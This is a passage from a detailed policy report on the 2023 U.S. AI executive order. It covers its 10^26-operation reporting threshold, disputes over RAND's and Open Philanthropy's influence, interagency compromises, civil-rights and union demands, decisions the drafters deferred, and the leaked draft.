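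The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made the survey a regular requirement. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The six-month limit partly answered Mace's complaint about reporting mere plans. After each notification, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new would have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. Commerce expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

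The drafters had told Commerce to set its own technical conditions, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Commerce used this power cautiously. It proposed to keep 10^26 for general models, but it rewrote the test for clusters:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
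| Speed of links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Theoretical top speed | 10^20 operations per second | The same, "without sparsity" |

The last change settled the dispute that a company with 40,000 H100s could have raised, in the company's favour. Commerce also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and defined "company" broadly enough to include universities.

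Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It said the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The proposal was still not final when AGORA collected a copy of it, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in mid-November. Trump revoked the order two months later.

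*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most companies do not disclose how many operations they use to train their models, so any count of the models above 10^26 in 2026 depends on outside estimates. If the doubling that Epoch described had continued from GPT-4's release, the largest models of autumn 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the threshold. This is a projection, but the leading models would exceed it even with much slower growth. The threshold was chosen to pick out the next generation of models, but by now it would include ordinary commercial products unless Commerce had raised it.

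### Is computing a good measure of danger?

Few researchers, even among those who support thresholds, think computing power is a reliable measure of a model's risk. Scharre called it a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that more computing usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous, but neither link is reliable. The paper still recommends computing power as a first filter because it is easy to measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar view and warns that better data and new designs can raise a model's abilities with no extra computing.

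Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, went further in a July 2024 paper, finding "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk, as quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 arbitrary and notes that some training methods get more from each operation. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that companies might build models just below the threshold to protect their secrets. Morrison Foerster expected the same, because Nvidia had already designed chips to fall just under the limits on exports to China.

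The investor Ben Horowitz had a different complaint, asking what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under section 4.2, the developer would have had to file reports but could still have trained and sold the model.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told ABC News that the 10^26 threshold was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". State Senator Scott Wiener, who put the same number into a California bill in 2024, defended it as a way to spare models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. Both arguments support using a threshold to decide who must answer questions, as the drafters did. But the rules also needed a second check for dangerous models efficient enough to fall below the threshold, and section 4.2 had none except a lower threshold for biology.

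The usefulness of the thresholds therefore depended largely on Commerce revising them. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model with a quarter of the computing and would not have to report it. If budgets grew while the threshold stayed the same, it would also cover more and more models that nobody considered alarming. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo advised California to make sure that a capable body regularly updates which models a policy covers. The drafters of the order had provided for such updates, but it was in force for less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether Commerce would keep up.

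The order's compute threshold of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended. California's governor vetoed Wiener's bill, but the state's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes that threshold as a standard for extra scrutiny. There is less agreement on what such rules should cover. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition and lists a compute threshold as only one of several approaches.

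The decision to rely on the Defense Production Act became relevant again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, the power to command companies, which Biden's drafters had not used. He also thought Order 14110 made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cited reports that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a model while officials looked at security concerns. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, said the administration's use of export controls on Anthropic amounted to a new licensing system.

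## RAND's drafts and the dispute over outside influence

Six weeks after the signing, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute that does much of its work for the federal government, had helped the White House write the order. His article suggested that some of section 4 came from RAND. The published text and the officials' interviews don't fully explain that section's origins. The article also started a dispute over whether a foundation worried about AI catastrophe had used RAND to put its ideas into federal policy.

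### What Politico reported and what RAND said

Bordelon wrote that RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that finding in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

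Bordelon also had a recording of an internal RAND meeting, which he discussed with a colleague, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Employees at the meeting objected to the institute's work on AI. Some staff feared that it had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI.

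Cruz, citing Bordelon's article, wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the draft. Matheny probably said this at the recorded meeting. If so, his remark is good evidence that RAND contributed, because he was speaking to colleagues and had no public criticism to answer yet. It doesn't show which clauses RAND drafted or how much of its wording survived.

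RAND has never denied contributing, but its descriptions of the work have varied. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, first said that RAND does research and then shares it with policymakers, as quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). According to Cruz, a spokesperson also said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided expertise "in response to requests from policymakers", according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

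These statements can all be true. Matheny could have told his staff about work that Alstott and others had done without him. But a denial two years later, when a new administration was hostile to the order, is weaker evidence than a remark made at the time.

The difference between "initial recommendations" and "requests from policymakers" matters more. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico, in a passage quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation, distinguished a "technical assistance operation", which helps officials carry out their own priorities, from an "influence operation", which supplies the priorities. RAND was giving technical assistance if a White House aide asked it how to describe a large computing cluster in legal language, but it had much more freedom to set the agenda if the aide asked what the government should do about AI. Nobody has published the requests or the drafts, so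 outsiders cannot tell which happened.

DailyAI wrote that RAND's work included drafting "the final documents", but no other account supports this. Not everyone at RAND took part. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats, said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*.

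### Alstott's six recommendations

The best public substitute for the drafts is *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony that Alstott (2023) gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, about six weeks before the signing. He recommended six actions. A year later, Cruz wrote in a letter that the order "captures all six", citing the testimony and the order but not comparing them point by point.

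| Alstott's recommendation | Closest part of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | 4.2 required reports on clusters and ordered customer checks for foreign users of cloud services | Reporting adopted; customer checks weakened; security requirement absent |
| 2. Developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps above a threshold of 10^26 operations | 4.2 used the same threshold but required only a report on the protections | Threshold adopted; duty weakened |
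| 3. Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | 4.1 ordered testing guidelines; 4.2 required companies to report their own results | Assessment weakened; power to hold back models absent |
| 4. Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | 4.2 required reports to the government only | Absent |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | 4.4 ordered a screening framework that bound buyers with federal research money | Weakened |
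| 6. Sellers screen DNA above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | 4.4 left the screening criteria to the White House science office | Weakened |

The order dealt with most of the same subjects, as Cruz said, but it adopted none of Alstott's six proposals in full. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong if "captures" means that the government did what Alstott asked.

Alstott's first recommendation and the order addressed the same subject but differed in scope. Alstott suggested covering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, whereas the order's threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. He also wanted owners to check anyone whose computation might be a training run for a powerful model. The order's customer checks applied only to foreigners, so an American could still have rented a cluster without being checked.

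A safe harbour protects people from legal consequences for disclosing certain information. Alstott's fourth recommendation would have given this protection to a company that discovered a way round its model's safeguards and warned its competitors and the government. Section 4.2 did not include it. An effective safe harbour would probably have needed legislation from Congress, because a President cannot cancel other people's legal claims.

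Alstott's third and most ambitious recommendation was a review process that he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Assessors would look at the risks before a company trained a model, developers would run safety tests and red-teaming at regular intervals during training, and a final review would come before release. A model that was not safe enough could be held until the company fixed the problem. He argued that finding problems early would also save companies time and money.

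The order gave no one the power to block a model's release. If a developer had tested a model before release and found that it could help a novice make a virus, Section 4.2 would have required the company to report the result and any steps it had taken in response, but would not have stopped it from releasing the model.

Biden did give the government some means of testing models itself. In section 4.1(b), he told the Department of Energy to develop tools within 270 days for evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to design safeguards against them. But officials only had to consult private laboratories "as appropriate". Under the order, they had no right to demand a model for testing and no power to act on a bad result.

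The order fell short of Alstott's recommendation, but White House officials did not necessarily dislike his idea. A power to stop releases would have needed a new law, and Alstott was addressing senators, who could write one. His private drafts for the White House may have been more modest, so the testimony is an imperfect guide to them.

He had wanted licences for some time. On 19 April 2023, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, according to Politico's October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. The White House began its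 work at about the same time, but the finished order does not require licences.

### What similar wording can prove

The figure of 10^26 is the most striking match between the testimony and the order. But Anderljung and colleagues had published that figure in July 2023, so Alstott and the drafters could both have taken it from their paper.

The dates also don't establish who influenced whom. If RAND staff had already been sending drafts to the White House, Alstott may have known what the order was likely to contain when he testified in September. In that case, some of the similarity would exist because his testimony reflected the drafters' plans, not because RAND had influenced them.

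Other matches have older sources. Nevo pointed out that the companies had promised in July to protect model weights, months before RAND published its report on the subject. They had accepted red-teaming at the same time, and biosecurity specialists had for years wanted tighter DNA screening. General statements are even weaker evidence of influence. Fox News said that the order mirrored effective altruist goals, citing, for example, the order's statement that using AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks", but almost any government could say that about almost any technology.

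Section 4 omits two of the more unusual details in Alstott's recommendations, his figure of 10,000 chips and his length of 50 base pairs. An aide who had pasted in the recommendations would probably have kept some of these details. Their absence is evidence against wholesale copying of the testimony, though RAND's drafts could have used other figures.

A dated draft would be much better evidence. The order has several precise numbers whose origin is unknown, such as the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models and the network speed of 100 gigabits per second for clusters. If a RAND document from the summer of 2023 contained both numbers, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to describe its role in detail and name everyone there who had advised federal officials on the order.

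For now, Bordelon's reporting and RAND's own statements are better evidence that RAND supplied material than any comparison of texts. The comparison is more useful for testing the claim that RAND got what it wanted. RAND's senior scientist did not get what they wanted, at least on the strongest measures.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the April 2023 gift to RAND, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the October gift.

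| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| May 2023 | $10 million, according to Politico | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same training and research fund; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same purposes as in October 2023 |

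The three gifts total $26 million, and each was for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Politico's "more than $15 million" covers the April and May gifts, while the $16 million in Cruz's letter covers those from April and October. The total may be higher, because Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which may be the May gift after a later increase.

Cruz described the $16 million as money for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which was Open Philanthropy's name for the programme that made the gifts. The money had broader uses, including the China centre. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, though the April gift could have. Hiday said RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

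The funders also had links to companies that the order would affect. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, in 2021, when it raised $124 million. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who recommended the April and October gifts, sat on Anthropic's board. In September 2023, while his staff were advising on rules for AI developers, Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors.

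RAND said it had reviewed the trust position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from the investment into philanthropy. Cruz described Matheny as a member of the trust in September 2024, but VentureBeat had reported that his term would end on 31 December 2023.

### From the White House to RAND

Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before advising it from outside. Matheny led its policy on technology and national security from posts at the National Security Council and the science office, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) submitted for a House hearing. He left in June 2022 and took over RAND the next month. Alstott, who had been an assistant director at the science office and a director at the National Security Council, also joined RAND in 2022. They would have known some of the people who later needed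 help with the order and how those people worked.

Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019, and Buchanan ran a project there on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the centre's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny then brought Buchanan into the White House on loan from Georgetown.

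Georgetown lent Buchanan to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit groups. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so the cost was ultimately covered by federal money rather than Open Philanthropy's.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that a connection with CSET did not mean the centre or its donors had dictated anyone's views.

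The documents concern Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. They don't cover the drafting in 2023 or show Buchanan receiving anything from RAND. They do show that one of the order's main drafters had worked for Matheny at Georgetown and entered government through him. That connection makes an informal exchange of ideas between the White House and RAND plausible, but it would have been plausible anyway because few people in Washington knew the subject.

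### Did a funded network set the agenda?

The critics' best argument is that a foundation can influence policy without giving anyone orders. It can choose researchers who already share its concerns and fund their institutes, so that they have a proposal ready when officials need one quickly. The officials may be entirely independent and still choose from options the foundation helped fund. Researchers who worry more about discrimination or privacy may have equally good ideas but no staff to turn them into draft clauses.

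Some of the evidence fits this description well. In a 2017 speech, Matheny told an audience of effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even junior staff could have great influence. Fox News quoted the speech at length. Open Philanthropy funded the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service with nearly $3 million. Horizon placed AI specialists in Congress, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and research institutes including RAND. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described newer groups in the same field, one of which received money indirectly from Open Philanthropy.

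Bordelon told Schreckinger that policy researchers who wanted stronger evidence for an AI catastrophe were reluctant to say so on the record because so many institutes depended on the same funder. If he is right, the apparent agreement among experts was weaker support for the rules than it looked. The same concern applies to the public evidence on the order. Paul Scharre's account of an official briefing is the best explanation of the 10^26 threshold. He works at the Center for a New American Security, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020 specifically for his research.

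Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the movement's focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would take up AI only once and would focus on the wrong problem. Such critics could challenge Alstott's testimony to senators that existing models could already assist biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND's own trial of chatbots, published four months later, did not clearly support that claim.

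Nevo defended RAND's help to officials as ordinary work, saying that RAND had provided research to policymakers for decades and that "it is literally what we do". Bordelon didn't think it unusual for RAND's leaders to come from the White House and keep advising it, but he objected to their links with a movement and its money. Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of Horizon, argued that the government needed technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower it. He hoped that permanent employees would one day make Horizon's fellowships unnecessary.

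This is a good defence of asking RAND for help, and it would apply to any administration trying to write detailed technical rules in seven months, but it is a weaker defence of keeping the help private. A reader of the order in October 2023 could not have known that RAND had supplied drafts, who had funded the institute's work or whether officials had asked anyone with different views for competing text. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where Horizon's fellows came from, and the same standard would have been useful for RAND's drafts.

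The order's content at least partly supports the claim that officials made their own decisions. They left out licensing and the power to hold back unsafe models, although legal limits may explain both omissions. They also devoted whole sections to workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network obsessed with catastrophe controlled the agenda. That idea is more plausible for section 4, which had the strictest rules.

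Whether the rules helped large companies depends on which rules the critics mean. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench those already ahead. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich developers and spare smaller ones. Raji's argument is convincing for a licence that every serious competitor would eventually need, but Levine's better fits section 4.2 as Biden signed it, because almost all small companies were far below its reporting threshold.

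Large companies could have gained in less direct ways, for instance if a focus on future catastrophe had drawn attention from copyright or privacy rules that would have cost them more. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can also lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves at the public's expense. RAND is not an AI company, so capture would have had to work through its funders' investments or its leaders' other positions. Those connections existed, but nobody has identified a clause that a company obtained through them.

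The argument has since become part of a larger political fight. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) report that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and that other Trump officials attacked the movement as dangerous or dystopian. They interpret the attacks as an effort to discredit broader public concern about AI before it leads to regulation. They also cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

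## Bargaining with the departments over the rest of the order

RAND's advice mainly concerned section 4. Most of the other sections gave work to departments, which could press their own ideas about that work through the interagency process, the meetings and written clearances in which departments comment on, change or block a White House draft. Nobody has published the comments the departments sent in 2023. Press reports describe some of the interests involved, and outside groups set out their demands in letters, but any account of who gave way on a particular clause is nearly always inferred from the order's wording.

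### What the departments wanted

Reed had to get officials with competing interests to agree on one policy. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, national security officials were preoccupied with China's and Russia's interest in military AI, and feared that those capabilities would spread to smaller countries and terrorists. Economic officials worried that foreign governments would overburden American companies with rules partly inspired by Washington's own. This gave them a reason to want a mild order, since other countries might copy a strict one and go further. The profile doesn't name anyone on either side or any clause they fought over.

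Buchanan later denied that safety and speed were in conflict. He told CSIS that early railways had many accidents until companies and the government agreed on safety standards, after which trains went faster. A security official who wanted to stay ahead of China could accept that argument, and so could an economic official who wanted companies to grow. But the argument is stronger for testing standards than for a rule that stops someone from using a product.

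Biden also gave Cabinet members questions to study, including how to classify the power of new models and how patent law applies to inventions by generative AI. The drafters addressed the patent question in section 5.2(c), which gave the Patent and Trademark Office 120 days to publish guidance on inventions made with AI, including worked examples. In early October, Biden told the Cabinet that AI would affect the work of every department and agency.

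Many agencies wanted technical staff, and the drafters were generous to them. Section 10.2 gave the government's personnel office 60 days to review whether agencies should be able to hire AI specialists directly, without the usual competition, 90 days to organise joint recruitment for several agencies, and 120 days to explain how agencies could offer higher pay. It also required a review, within 180 days, of what the government's civil engineers should know about AI. These measures may be so specific because few officials had a reason to oppose them.

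### Signs of compromise in the wording

Visas were harder, because employers wanted foreign experts and unions had reason to worry about American workers. Before sponsoring a foreign worker for permanent residence, an employer must normally show that no qualified American is available. The Labor Department exempts occupations on a list called Schedule A. In section 5.1(e), the drafters gave the department 45 days to ask the public, including industry and worker advocates, which occupations were short of American workers. They did not add any AI jobs to the list themselves. On the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, they told the Department of Homeland Security to "continue" changes it was already making.

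These clauses look like compromises between officials who wanted more foreign talent and officials who answered to unions, though nobody has reported such a dispute.

Section 10.1(f) discouraged agencies from imposing "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. The drafters probably included this because some agencies had already blocked chatbots or were considering it. Agencies could still limit access to a particular service after assessing its risks, but the drafters expected them to allow generative AI at least for experiments and routine, low-risk work.

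The long lists of officials to consult may also reflect bargaining. Section 4.4(b) requires the White House science office to consult eight named officials, including the Attorney General and the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, about DNA screening. Consultation lets a department object before a decision but gives it no veto. The White House gives up little by adding a name, although each one slows the work.

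### What civil-rights groups and unions asked for

The administration announced in July that it was preparing an order, and civil-rights groups responded within two weeks. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Vice President Harris on 3 August, with copies to Zients, Prabhakar and the domestic policy adviser, Neera Tanden. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023) asked the White House to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding, including on law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The ACLU cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongfully arrested after faulty facial recognition matches, and said the public knew almost nothing about the systems that agencies such as the FBI and CIA were developing or using.

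On the same day, the Center for American Progress (2023) sent Biden and Harris a letter from nine organisations. The signatories included the Center for Democracy & Technology and the NAACP, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023). They wanted agencies to use only AI shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory.

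Labour groups joined a second letter, which the Center for American Progress (2023) sent on 5 September. More than 60 organisations had signed by then (Axios, 2023). They wanted the Blueprint to bind contractors and federal grant recipients as well as agencies. They also wanted no exemption for police or national security (Consumer Action, 2023). In October a group of congressional Democrats made much the same request in a letter that cited the Blueprint's five principles, published by the Office of Senator Markey.

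Business groups opposed binding rules, and by early August Axios (2023) was describing a split over them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) said that mandating the Blueprint would badly damage the country's ability to compete. It pointed out that the administration itself had called the document a white paper, not government policy, and it requested records about the document from two agencies.

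| Request from the ACLU or its allies | Closest part of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding on agencies | 10.1(b)(iv): minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety, due in 150 days | Largely met for ordinary government uses |
| Cover police and intelligence agencies | 7.1(b) and 4.8: a report and a separate memorandum | Mostly postponed |
| Cover contractors and state programmes that receive federal money | 10.1(b)(viii) and 7.2(b): advice on AI that agencies buy; plans and guidance for public benefits | Partly met |
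| Order agencies to plan enforcement against discriminatory AI | 7.1(a): a meeting of civil-rights offices within 90 days, and coordination | Weakened |
| Issue guidance for employers and landlords | 7.3(a) and (c): guidance for federal contractors and on tenant screening | Largely met |
| Withdraw systems with an especially high risk of discrimination | None | Left to the budget office |

The first row is the clearest compromise because the Blueprint stayed advisory but some of its practices would become binding on agencies. Other binding practices came from the AI Risk Management Framework, as Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues had requested in July. Lieu welcomed the result in a collection of reactions that the White House (2023) published the day after the signing. In the same collection, the Chamber praised the order's help with skilled workers, government resources and standards.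 Civil-rights groups had won duties for agencies, and businesses had avoided a general rule for the private sector.

That did not satisfy every trade group. NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, called the order an "AI red tape wish list" (Axios, 2023). Those companies also belonged to groups that welcomed the order, so a trade group's statement does not reliably show what its members wanted.

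The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had campaigned on algorithmic bias, welcomed provisions such as the one directing the housing department to examine how using screening software could break the law.

The drafters recognized unions in the order but did not require companies to negotiate with their workers over AI. In section 2(c), they wrote that workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Section 6 gave the Labor Department 180 days to publish principles and best practices for employers, consulting unions as it saw fit. Other agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to adopt this guidance. The Labor Department also had to explain that employers who use AI to monitor staff must still pay them for all their hours, as the law already required.

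Union leaders praised the order anyway. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, said he was deeply encouraged that Biden had recognised collective bargaining as a safeguard. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also welcomed that language but said there was "much ground to cover". The unions' aims before the signing, beyond the demands in the September letter, are less well documented.

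In its collection, the White House quoted the head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law calling the order a critical step against algorithmic bias. It left out the criticism in the committee's own announcement that the order did not sufficiently address harmful police uses, such as discriminatory facial recognition.

### Five decisions the drafters put off

On five contested subjects, the drafters ordered more work, or merely encouraged it, instead of setting a rule.

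| Subject | What they wrote | Deadline | Evidence of a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of AI | The Attorney General reports to the President | 29 October 2024 | Outside demands reported; internal dispute inferred |
| Openly released model weights | Commerce consults the public and reports | 26 July 2024 | Inferred |
| Copyright | The head of the patent office makes recommendations | 270 days, or 180 days after a Copyright Office study, whichever was later | Inferred |
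| Independent regulators | They "are encouraged" to act | 180 days for guidance on tenant screening; none for most other requests | Inferred, with a clear legal reason |
| Military and intelligence uses | Officials draft a separate memorandum | 26 July 2024 | Outside demands reported; internal dispute inferred |

Section 7.1(b) required the Attorney General to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, parole, prisons, forensic work, surveillance and crime prediction. The report had to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits". Police chiefs and civil-rights groups could both see their concerns reflected in these requirements.

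Section 7.2(a) contains a stronger sign that enforcement officials had defended their interests. The drafters told agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI in federal programmes and benefits, then added that this "does not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement authorities". The instruction therefore applied when an agency used software to decide who received a benefit, but probably not when it used similar software to choose whom to prosecute for fraud. The Blueprint had also taken a lighter approach to police, which had alarmed advocates, so the drafters may have been keeping to an earlier agreement.

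The exemption was partial, because federal police were still subject to the minimum practices in section 10.1, which excluded only national security systems. But when the budget office issued those practices in March 2024, the ACLU said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut them. On the day of the signing, Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, had already said it was unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from police use of AI.

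The Justice Department published its report in December 2024, seven weeks before Trump revoked the order. Much of the decision then fell to the states. According to the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy*, Trump's December 2025 order called for federal policy to override some state AI laws but left states free to regulate their own police.

**Open weights.** In section 4.6, the drafters balanced "substantial benefits to innovation" against "substantial security risks". They asked about the risks of people retraining a model or removing its safeguards, the benefits of open models for research, including safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both. No report says which officials wanted restrictions, but the choice of office may be a clue. The drafters gave these questions to Commerce's telecommunications and information agency, which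 advises on internet policy and was more likely to start with the benefits of openness than the department's export control bureau.

At the end of July 2024, the agency advised the government in its report to monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not to restrict open weights for the time being. Postponing the decision had allowed the agency to consider public comments that the drafters did not have in 2023.

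Artists and publishers wanted control over the use of their work in AI training, while developers wanted freedom to use what was already online. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, not a department under the President's direct control, so the drafters could not settle the dispute by instructing it. They told the head of the patent office to consult the Copyright Office's director and then recommend possible executive actions on both the use of copyrighted works in training and the protection of works made with AI.

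The wording of the deadline made a long delay possible. The Copyright Office published its study in parts, the first on 31 July 2024. Even if the deadline ran from that first part, the recommendations would not have been due until 27 January 2025, a week after Trump revoked the order. While in force, the order therefore never required an answer to the question that probably mattered most to writers and musicians.

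The order could only encourage independent regulators to act. Section 7.3(c) gave the housing secretary and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the same 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening, but it used "shall" for the secretary and "is encouraged to" for the director. Section 8(a) encouraged regulators, with no deadline, to consider new rules and to make clear that companies must check any AI service they buy.

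Some regulators did act. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. It did so under its power to study industries, which the ACLU had asked it to use. In February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. Both actions fit what the drafters had encouraged, but neither commission needed the order to take them.

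**Military and intelligence uses.** Section 4.8 called for a draft National Security Memorandum, a presidential directive to the security agencies. It had to cover the adoption of AI for national security, safeguards where that use might affect people's rights or safety, and the threat from adversaries' AI. The safeguards were to protect Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", foreigners. The ACLU had wanted the order itself to cover these agencies, because AI might help decide whom the government watches or kills.

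The drafters made the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy (Reed's post) jointly responsible for the proposal. This probably prevented the security agencies from writing the terms alone, though no participant has said that was the purpose. Buchanan told CSIS that the order itself contained some national security, "but not a ton".

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. A framework issued with it banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The critics got some limits a year later, but the agencies they most distrusted would apply them, largely out of public view. Common Dreams quoted another group, Demand Progress, which promised after the order's release to work for restraints on military and police uses of AI.

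### What the leaked draft shows

Politico, Axios and Bloomberg each obtained a draft a few days before the signing. Bloomberg's copy was dated 23 October and was 111 pages long, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023). Axios saw a draft with the same date, and the quotations and summaries in its *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) allow a limited comparison with the signed text.

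Almost everything in the draft matches the signed order. The draft already had the hiring guidance for federal contractors, the tenant-screening guidance and the immigration measures. A passage promising "rigorous regulation" appears in the same words in section 2(d) of the order, so nobody removed it in the last week before signing. Bloomberg's account, which the South China Morning Post reprinted as *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, also describes the requirement that developers report their training and testing.

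The wording on regulators of housing finance and consumer lending differs slightly between the draft and the signed order. Axios quoted the draft as saying that they "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate" to evaluate underwriting models, which lenders use to decide who gets a loan. In the signed text they "are encouraged to consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate", to make the companies they regulate evaluate the models. Somebody may have added "to consider" to soften the request, perhaps to protect the regulators' independence. But Axios quoted only a few words, so the rest of the draft sentence could have matched the signed text.

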